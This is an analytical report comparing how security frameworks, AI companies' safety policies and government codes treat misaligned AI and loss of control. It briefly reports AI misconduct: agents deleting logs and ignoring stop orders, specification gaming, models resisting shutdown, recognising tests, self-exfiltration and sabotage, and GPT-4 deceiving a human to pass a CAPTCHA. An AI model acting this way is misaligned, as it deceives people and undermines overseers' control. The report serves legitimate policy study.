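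The agencies are less clear in the scenario that opens their section on behaviour risks. A malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. The agent does what the insider wants, so the scenario illustrates excessive permissions better than unintended aims.

Cisco separates the two causes more strictly. If a user, an attacker, a tool or a document introduced the new direction, Cisco classifies the failure as goal hijacking. It uses the term goal drift only when it can identify no outside instruction. It places what appears to be the same database deletion under "Excessive Agency", because the agent exceeded its authority and ignored an order to stop, without an attacker or an exploit. Cisco makes this division because "the controls you would build for each are different". Its test for drift would misclassify a well-hidden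 injection until somebody found it.

### MITRE ATLAS still starts from an attacker

ATLAS has kept the threat model it began with. Microsoft and MITRE released its predecessor, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, in October 2020. According to MITRE, their collaborators included Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA and Airbus. The matrix was meant to get security teams to take attacks on machine learning seriously. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported that many security analysts saw such attacks as a futuristic concern, even though the first official vulnerability notices for machine learning software had just appeared.

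ATLAS catalogues tactics, which are an attacker's immediate goals, and techniques, which are ways to achieve them. This format assumes that somebody is carrying out an attack. For example, the entry for the tactic AI Model Access begins "The adversary is attempting to gain some level of access". A defender could still use ATLAS to recognise credential theft by a misaligned agent, since the agent might steal credentials in much the same way as a human intruder.

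MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes new techniques for attacking agents, which MITRE developed with the security company Zenity. The same release added a grade for the evidence behind each technique:

- "Feasible" means that researchers have shown the technique to work.
- "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system.
- "Realized" means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

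If an agent disabled its own monitoring at a real company without outside prompting, the incident wouldn't qualify for the highest grade, because there would be no threat actor. The 2020 matrix was already a catalogue of adversaries' methods, as its name indicates, and there is no sign that an earlier version covered misalignment, so this limit isn't evidence of dilution.

### Misaligned objectives in the US request

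CAISI's request states the threat most clearly of the five documents. NIST divides the novel risks of agents into three groups: attacks on a model during training or use, backdoors deliberately placed in a model, and harmful behaviour by "uncompromised models". The third group includes models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, as the agent that blocks security updates does. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* adds that models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". So CAISI treats misalignment as a security problem, whereas Lin and colleagues would leave it to safety specialists.

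NIST also mentions catastrophic harm to public safety through chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons "or other analogous threats". It connects this harm to security vulnerabilities in general, not specifically to misaligned objectives. The request excludes the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, so it covers a hospital's own agent damaging records unprompted but not a criminal using an agent to attack the hospital.

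NIST's detailed questions cover misalignment less than the introduction does. The only example they give of a safeguard in the model itself is resistance to prompt injection, and NIST doesn't ask how to discover what aims a model learned in training. Some questions could still produce useful answers about misalignment. NIST asks what information model developers should pass on to the companies that build agents, how risks differ when a developer uses an agent internally, and whether operators can undo an agent's unwanted actions.

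The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that NIST received more than 80 substantive replies, and identifies indirect prompt injection as the threat respondents agreed was most important. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, named prompt injection and multi-agent dynamics as possible threats and warned against overly prescriptive regulation. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, cited research on models that resist shutdown. The emphasis on prompt injection is understandable, since it affects products that companies already sell. It doesn't mean that respondents rejected misalignment as a threat, because a summary of common positions is weak evidence about less common ones.

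NIST's official *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents present new security threats and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

### Misalignment as a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability

NIST includes misaligned models because their behaviour may threaten confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), integrity (nobody improperly alters the data or the systems) or availability (everything works when people need it). These are the traditional goals of information security.

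This wording lets a security team act without first deciding whether a model has aims. If an agent copies a password file, it breaches confidentiality whether the cause was an injected instruction, a reasoning error or a hidden goal. The team already has access controls, logs and incident procedures, so it doesn't need a new department. The Technology Policy Institute found that respondents most commonly favoured extending existing guidance over creating a new regime. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to manage AI security within their established cybersecurity frameworks.

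The wording also covers much of what people fear most. An agent trying to escape human control would probably have to disable monitoring, steal credentials or use computers without permission, which are all ordinary security breaches. Preventing these breaches makes loss of control less likely, even if a company's security staff have never considered misalignment.

Misconduct within an agent's permissions is much harder to classify as a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Suppose the accounts department's email agent is allowed to write to suppliers and choose which messages to answer. If it lies to a supplier about an old price or leaves refund requests unanswered, it leaks no secrets, changes no stored records and disrupts no systems. One could stretch "integrity" to include the truth of everything an agent writes, but then the security team would be responsible for every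 false sentence.

According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST in their replies that the definitions of an incident in the federal information security law and in NIST's incident response guide do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. If a company's definition of an incident requires unauthorised access, its staff may have no procedure for reporting or investigating such a case.

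A definition based on breaches also focuses on a late stage, because a model that behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested won't breach anything until someone deploys it. The Australian-led guidance warns about this behaviour, but detecting it requires studying the model itself, which is mainly the developer's job.

*Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026), from a small commenter called The Box Commons, takes the objection further. It calls NIST's approach "dangerously incomplete" because a technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm through its behaviour. This is correct in principle, since an agent with full authority over a chemical plant could cause an explosion using only permitted commands. A security engineer might reply that the agent should never have had that authority, and the Australian-led guidance does tell organisations never to grant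 agents broad or unrestricted access. That advice will become harder to follow as companies delegate more work to agents.

*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) proposes widening the security concept of integrity to protect an agent's beliefs, goals and reasoning as well as its software. It cites a case in which GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out, without exploiting any software flaw. GPT-4 posed as a person with impaired vision and persuaded a human to solve the test. The proposal would bring such behaviour within a security framework, but it depends on methods for checking an agent's goals, which CoSAI described in 2025 as an area in urgent need of research.

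Another solution is to record the cause of a failure separately from the harm. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, do this in a framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a local university. They distinguish three ways in which an agent system can fail:

- The agent itself fails, because of poor performance, misalignment or unreliability.
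- A malicious outsider manipulates it.
- A tool or resource malfunctions.

Users then match the failure to a security hazard, such as a data breach, or a safety hazard, such as injury to a user, so misalignment can stay on the list even when the harm isn't a security breach. But Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. That rule keeps the list manageable, but it could exclude a catastrophic risk without precedent.

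### The Cloud Security Alliance's catastrophic-risk supplement

The Cloud Security Alliance is adding catastrophic risks to an existing set of general controls. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) presented the original matrix as a way to develop and use AI securely and responsibly. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists 243 control objectives covering risks such as adversarial machine learning, the governance of training data and model integrity. The Alliance released version 1.1 in June 2026, with 247 objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

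In April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance argued that many existing controls were too abstract to validate, too static to capture how a system behaves while it runs, and too narrow for systemic failures. Its planned annex will identify which controls in the matrix relate to catastrophic risk, add the missing ones, and specify what evidence an independent assessor would need. Possible tests include whether an agent can bypass human approval, whether kill switches and rollback work under pressure, and whether monitoring can detect unexpected behaviour. Most of these tests are useful even without an attacker.

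The annex is still in progress. Under the April timetable, control wording was due by September 2026, test methods by December, and pilot assessments in the first half of 2027. In its August press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) said that an expert group would develop the controls and then try them out on real organisations. The target date for completion is December 2027.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* adds catastrophic risks to a shared framework, but outside money and expertise may explain this more than agreement among the Alliance's members. The project page names the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving as the founding benefactor, and the expert group brings in specialists in AI safety and national security.

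Because the annex is separate, a supplier could meet all 247 general objectives and ignore it, and a customer who asked only about the matrix wouldn't notice. The emphasis on auditable evidence may also favour some controls over others, since an assessor can watch a kill switch work but has no comparable way to inspect a model's aims.

### Studies of coverage

A document can mention a risk without giving readers much help in reducing it, so Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) measured coverage in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They scored 16 security and governance frameworks on a three-point scale against each of 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. To compile the threats, they used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidates, had a specialist review them, and organised the result into nine categories. OWASP's work on agents had the highest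 coverage, at 65.3%. The weakest category was non-determinism, meaning that the same input can lead an agent to act differently, with an average score of 1.231. Five threats had no coverage in any framework.

Nguyen and colleagues state that no framework covers a majority of any category, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 65.3%. This may be because the percentage is an average score divided by the maximum of three. If the lowest score is one, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. The study also says little about misalignment, because none of its nine categories is about a model's aims, and it deliberately leaves out threats that apply equally to a single model.

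*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) covers government documents, not security standards, but it usefully separates mentioning a risk from covering it well. Of the 123 documents that mention AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 40 (32.5%) cover the subject well. Of the 267 that mention governance failures, 107 (40.1%) cover them well. Most documents that mention a risk devote no more than a few sentences to it. By this standard, the single clause on misaligned objectives in CAISI's request would probably count only as a mention.

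The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises OWASP's top-ten lists on similar grounds. It calls them accessible and testable but intentionally narrow, with little detail on how attacks appear in practice and little help in choosing controls.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) checks whether each of 487 recorded cases, including research demonstrations, fits any of the ten entries in OWASP's agent list. It excludes 36 cases as outside the list's subject, mostly failures of perception or planning in systems that don't use generative AI. The other 451 each fit at least one entry, and 350 of them fit more than one.

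That is complete coverage by one measure, but the categories are broad. The registry's rule for Rogue Agents applies to any agent that behaves "harmfully or deceptively" outside its intended function or authorised scope, and it explicitly includes agents that an attacker operates. A criminal's hacking agent that does what its owner wants can therefore receive the same code as an agent that deceives its owner. The number of Rogue Agents cases would be a poor estimate of how often models misbehave on their own.

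## What happened to catastrophic risks when AI companies pooled their safety frameworks?

CoSAI, OWASP and MITRE started from security problems and added misalignment later, if at all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind started their frontier safety frameworks with catastrophic risk, so any dilution of that focus should be easier to see there. All three companies have kept misalignment or closely related risks on their lists, but they have weakened their commitments on those risks, mainly in revisions to their own frameworks rather than in joint texts.

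### Autonomy and misalignment in three frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI graded models from low to critical in each. It promised to release only models that scored medium or lower after safeguards, and to stop developing any that still scored critical.

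OpenAI's April 2025 revision tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance on tests, and the undermining of safeguards into a separate group of "research categories". It studies these risks but has no thresholds for them that would trigger safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle it through its usage rules.

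Google DeepMind shifted its focus towards misalignment. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, set a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself. In February 2025 the company replaced this with a section on deceptive alignment, under which it checks whether a model can reason about its situation well enough to undermine human control unnoticed. If so, the company's first response is to monitor the model's reasoning automatically. Google DeepMind said it was still researching what to do about more capable models. A September 2025 revision added harmful manipulation, much the same subject that OpenAI had removed five months earlier.

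| Company | First version | Later version | Change to the list | Change to the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model autonomy (December 2023) | Autonomy and undermining safeguards are research categories; self-improvement is tracked (April 2025) | Kept | Weaker for autonomy, which no longer has a trigger |
| Google DeepMind | Autonomous acquisition of resources (May 2024) | Deceptive alignment, then a wider section on misalignment (2025) | More explicit | Monitoring, but adoption may depend on other companies |
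| Anthropic | Autonomous replication (September 2023) | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings (July 2026) | More explicit | More reporting; a duty to delay only under certain competitive conditions |

A risk that stays on the list with a weaker duty keeps some of the scrutiny that a deleted risk loses. The company will probably keep testing for it, and outsiders can ask for the results. But outsiders can no longer point to a promise that the company would stop anything because of a bad result.

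### Anthropic's list since 2023

Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to follow because it publishes a log of them in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In the policy's first version, a model's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this trigger to a "checkpoint", which leads only to more testing and faster preparation. It said it had chosen the trigger before it understood the threats well, and no longer thought such abilities called for the stricter standard. The same revision added a threshold for models that significantly advance AI research.

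Anthropic has also narrowed the range of human adversaries it plans for. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are graded sets of safeguards, and in May 2025 it decided that the third level, ASL-3, need not stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Previously it had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Its first reason was that a few employees who might steal a model add little to the risk of weapons misuse, which is more likely to come from many users sharing a way around the safeguards. Its second was that the threat it associated with automated research generally involved "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" rather than theft.

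Human insiders appear again in the part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) on automated research. Anthropic itself plans to have AI search its development logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. For the whole industry, the policy goes further and recommends that developers make a strong argument that even insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive, would get no significant help from the models in causing a catastrophe.

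Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds, but not misalignment. The 2025 versions of its framework covered these weapons along with chemical and biological ones, while the table in version 3.0 covers only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI had demoted nuclear and radiological weapons ten months earlier. Anthropic still names weapons development as a field in which automated research could be dangerous, but for now it tests only for automation of AI research.

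Some revisions narrow a threshold in one respect and widen it in another. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, version 3.0 required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while version 3.4 requires damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But a model used to qualify if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team of experts, and now it must be able to replace the kind of world-leading specialist that such a project would otherwise need to recruit. The new threshold may therefore be easier or harder to cross, depending on the model.

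Misalignment, meanwhile, became more prominent. The category called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" in version 3.0 had become "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" by version 3.4, though its definition barely changed. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that are capable enough of subterfuge that they could plausibly commit sabotage with irreversible consequences. The sabotage must substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic's main near-term example is a model used inside an AI company, which could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A model can meet the definition if it could commit such sabotage when something led it to try, even without proof that it has bad aims.

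The duty to report on misalignment also grew. Under the older rule, which Anthropic described in a February 2026 note, the company had to identify the most pressing misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them once a model crossed a certain research threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective, so it published a report on sabotage risk anyway. Version 3.0 made such reporting routine, with a Risk Report every three to six months covering every model publicly available at the time.

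Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes about sixty pages to misalignment, the first autonomy threat it covers. Its argument has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all situations without Anthropic knowing. In a section on limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Claude also reviewed the assessment, which is an odd choice because the assessment is about whether Claude can be trusted, though its comments can do little harm if humans reach the verdict.

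### The end of the unilateral pause

The larger change in version 3.0 is to what Anthropic must do if its safeguards fall behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research organisation, says the first policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

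In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with a list of its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and a list of more demanding recommendations for the industry. It wants to advance the recommendations by example and by lobbying but won't commit to following them alone. For misalignment, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. It expects to meet this standard continually but doesn't guarantee it, since models may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

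The policy still contains three promises that depend on competitors, two of which can require a delay:

- If Anthropic is about to have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
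- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Suppose Anthropic is level with three rivals, one of which has poor safeguards. Neither ground for delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are careful. It therefore has no duty to wait in a close race with a careless rival, which is when many people would most want it to have one.

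Anthropic deliberately designed the policy this way. It argues that total risk depends on all developers, and that if the careful ones stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on leading models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and reports that the head of Google DeepMind had voiced similar concerns. Google DeepMind likewise warns in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Under its April 2025 revision, OpenAI can relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledges doing so.

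Anthropic's announcement (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. A personal defence from inside the company, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The author concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

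Critics objected that people had relied on that impression. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers considered the commitments broken. Some had concluded that safety promises from AI companies were worthless, since other companies were unlikely to make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. In a second post, thezvi called flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and suggested that the policy's exact wording therefore mattered less than usual.

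The collective-action argument is sound up to a point, since a pause by one company may give another the lead. But Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of a problem. The change also fits poorly with the company's own strategy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by its chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. A promise to stop regardless of what rivals do would be a strong example of such a practice. Other companies can copy a conditional promise too, but if each waits for the others, none of them has to stop.

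### A threshold met in November 2026

The first serious test of the new policy came within nine months and concerned the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic has had trouble defining. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, or is expected to double, for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation.

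Doubling the pace is a demanding test because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, so the effective scale of AI training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years bring a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so at double speed a single year would have to bring the same. Under the July revision, Anthropic doesn't count the threshold as met if AI tools only keep progress steady by offsetting a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without them. Anthropic reasons that the trend would then continue instead of accelerating.

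*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 10 November, in which the company declared that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The day before, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

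METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop, and it must delay only under the promises about competitors. It plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically, pursue ambitious security research, and publish findings that an outside party reviews.

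METR's outside review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern about research secrets, and METR lists important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but readers who doubt the conclusions can't check most of the evidence behind them.

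Later in November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants laws that include testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improvement. Since April, Anthropic's policy had explicitly allowed it to pause even when none of its commitments required it. The delay is evidence against the view that flexibly worded policies never change what companies do. But it was entirely voluntary, and a management under more commercial pressure could have decided against it without breaking the policy.

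### The Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This is the main text that companies have agreed on together, and it predates most of these revisions. The companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks, define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold. That promise is in one respect stronger than those in the revisions, because it makes no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead.

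Each company decides which risks count as severe and sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and other trusted parties where appropriate. Governments at the same summit in Seoul issued a separate ministerial statement that is more specific. It mentions AI help with chemical and biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight through deception or self-replication. Misalignment was under discussion at the summit, but the companies' text neither includes nor excludes it.

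A company could leave out misalignment and still comply with the Seoul text, and some did. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, set thresholds only for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats. South Korea's Naver made loss of control one of its two main risks, and xAI also included it. The Seoul agreement did not lead stricter companies to drop risks from their lists or others to add them.

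METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sets passages from the published frameworks side by side, grouped by subject. The December 2025 edition covers twelve companies, though twenty had signed the commitments by then. The elements include capability thresholds, protection against model theft, and conditions for halting deployment or development. This method shows whether a framework covers a subject, but not how strongly the company has committed itself, because a firm promise and a loose intention can count as the same element.

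*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The percentages depend on the researchers' choice of criteria, and a framework written for a young technology may deserve some leniency when compared with those of older industries. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, because the companies that signed in Seoul had promised to explain when they would stop.

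In February, Anthropic withdrew a promise that few of its competitors had made in comparable detail, as these results show. Its new policy is in some tension with the Seoul text, which it signed. Anthropic could answer that its thresholds mark where heightened safeguards are needed, not where risk becomes intolerable, and that the Seoul text leaves it free to decide where risk becomes intolerable.

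In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which CoSAI's charter mentions. The Forum's June 2025 report on risk taxonomies and thresholds brings the companies closer to a common vocabulary. It mainly discusses the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and autonomous AI. But the report is guidance on writing a framework. Members answer to their own boards, not to the Forum, if they set a lenient threshold or revise a strict one.

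| Shared text | Risks named | Who sets the thresholds | What happens when a model crosses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Severe risks, without a list | Each company, with outside input | The company follows its own published process; in the extreme case it does not develop or deploy the model |
| Frontier Model Forum report (June 2025) | Mainly weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy | Each company | Each company's framework decides |
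| Published deadlines under the White House Accord (December 2026) | "Model safety", without a list | Each company, through internal standards | Not specified; a board committee reviews compliance |

### The White House Accord

The newest shared text focuses mainly on oversight. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026, as a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title doesn't limit the Accord to systems far beyond human ability. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which some accounts list under its parent company, SpaceX, signed the Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments concern internal controls, audits and board oversight.

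The Accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out the ones that the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force in early December:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team; appoint an outside auditor; publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls |
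| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls; try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

The auditors are due a month before the standards they might audit against, which is a little strange. This could work well if they help shape the standards. Their first task could also be to confirm that a company follows rules it has only just written. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

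The Accord's reception has been mixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei is more favourable and says the Accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access much like an employee's. How similar they are will depend on the contracts. An auditor who checks documents once a year will learn much less about a model's behaviour than an evaluator who can watch it at work. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that even generous access doesn't guarantee the public will see the evidence.

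As of 6 December, the published deadlines did not settle the most important questions about the threat model. They did not specify which risks the auditors must examine, and "model safety" could mean anything from offensive answers to sabotage by a misaligned model. They also did not specify how dangerous a model may be before a company has to act, what the company must do then, or whether anyone outside the company and the government would read the auditor's findings.

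It is therefore too early to say whether the Accord has dropped misalignment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all cover it in their own frameworks, and Anthropic also includes it in its recommendations for the whole industry. If the January standards leave it out, the drafts would have to be public before anyone could tell whether the companies had removed it or never proposed it. The standards may also matter beyond the six companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force. If it does, rules that the companies wrote for themselves could become the starting point for binding rules.

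## Which risks survived when these frameworks became codes and laws?

Governments have begun to turn lists of AI risks into codes and laws, and they have kept the catastrophic risks mostly intact. Every draft of the European Union's code for advanced AI models kept loss of control on the mandatory list, while large-scale discrimination became a risk for companies to consider. California, New York and Illinois include models that evade human control in their definitions of catastrophic risk, but only where very large harm is foreseeable.

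### The list of systemic risks, draft by draft

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts chosen by the EU's AI Office led the drafting, and hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part.

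In the table below, "mandatory" means a company following the Code must assess the risk. "To be considered" means the Code names the risk but lets the company decide whether its model poses that risk on a systemic scale.

| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
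| Chemical and biological weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory, if illegal | To be considered | To be considered |
| Other rights harms, such as loss of privacy | Absent from the main list | To be considered | To be considered | To be considered |

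DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, a law firm summary, lists six types of risk from the November text, the sixth being the use of models to automate AI research. Companies had to base their risk assessments on this list, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*. The EU AI Office then used a feedback form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), to ask participants which risks to add and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

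The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) puts such images on a separate list for consideration, along with privacy and surveillance. It also merges automated research into the entry on loss of human oversight, without saying who suggested the change. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) returns to the older name, "loss of control", which the chairs said stakeholders had found clearer.

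The definition of that risk also became more direct. The second draft described an inability to oversee and control "powerful autonomous" AI that might threaten public safety. The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment first among the possible causes, then others such as deception and power-seeking, none of which requires an outside attacker.

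The same chapter's security rules treat the model as a possible adversary. A company must state which threat actors its defences are meant to stop, including insiders, and the glossary defines insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems", such as a model copying itself out of secure storage. CoSAI's Risk Map has no such entry. The minimum outside attacker a company must plan for is less formidable, a non-state group comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The company must also plan for any other attackers it expects, which could include states, but it decides for itself which to expect.

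The Code covers more types of weapons than some company policies do. Its weapons entry includes nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical and biological ones, and companies must define measurable risk tiers for that entry. OpenAI and Anthropic have both removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds in their own frameworks, but they also committed to signing the Code. They could still cover those weapons in documents written for the EU.

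### The argument over discrimination

The public record doesn't show who asked the chairs to take discrimination off the mandatory list. The AI Office had told participants in the first round that it would keep their survey responses confidential, and the chairs didn't attribute the change to anyone. In the third draft, they said they wanted the list to focus on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and they thought other laws dealt better with some other risks. Those laws included the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The chairs stressed that they still considered the risks serious.

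The opponents are easier to identify. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes effects on fundamental rights. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also lists harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples. A joint letter from civil society groups, which the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) published the same month, warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had identified, and that the company could argue it needn't give other developers information about optional risks it had not selected.

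The disagreement is about what "specific" means. A simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate against thousands of people, so the risk arguably isn't specific to advanced models. But less advanced models can also help with fraud and manipulation, and manipulation stayed on the list. The chairs' best answer is that manipulation becomes more dangerous as models become more persuasive, whereas the harm from discrimination depends more on how many people a model affects. The final text follows this reasoning by making a link to advanced capabilities an essential feature of a systemic risk, and growth with a model's reach only a contributing one.

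The second reason has weakened since 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has delayed the Act's obligations for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The chairs had expected the law to address discrimination partly through those obligations. Data protection law still applies.

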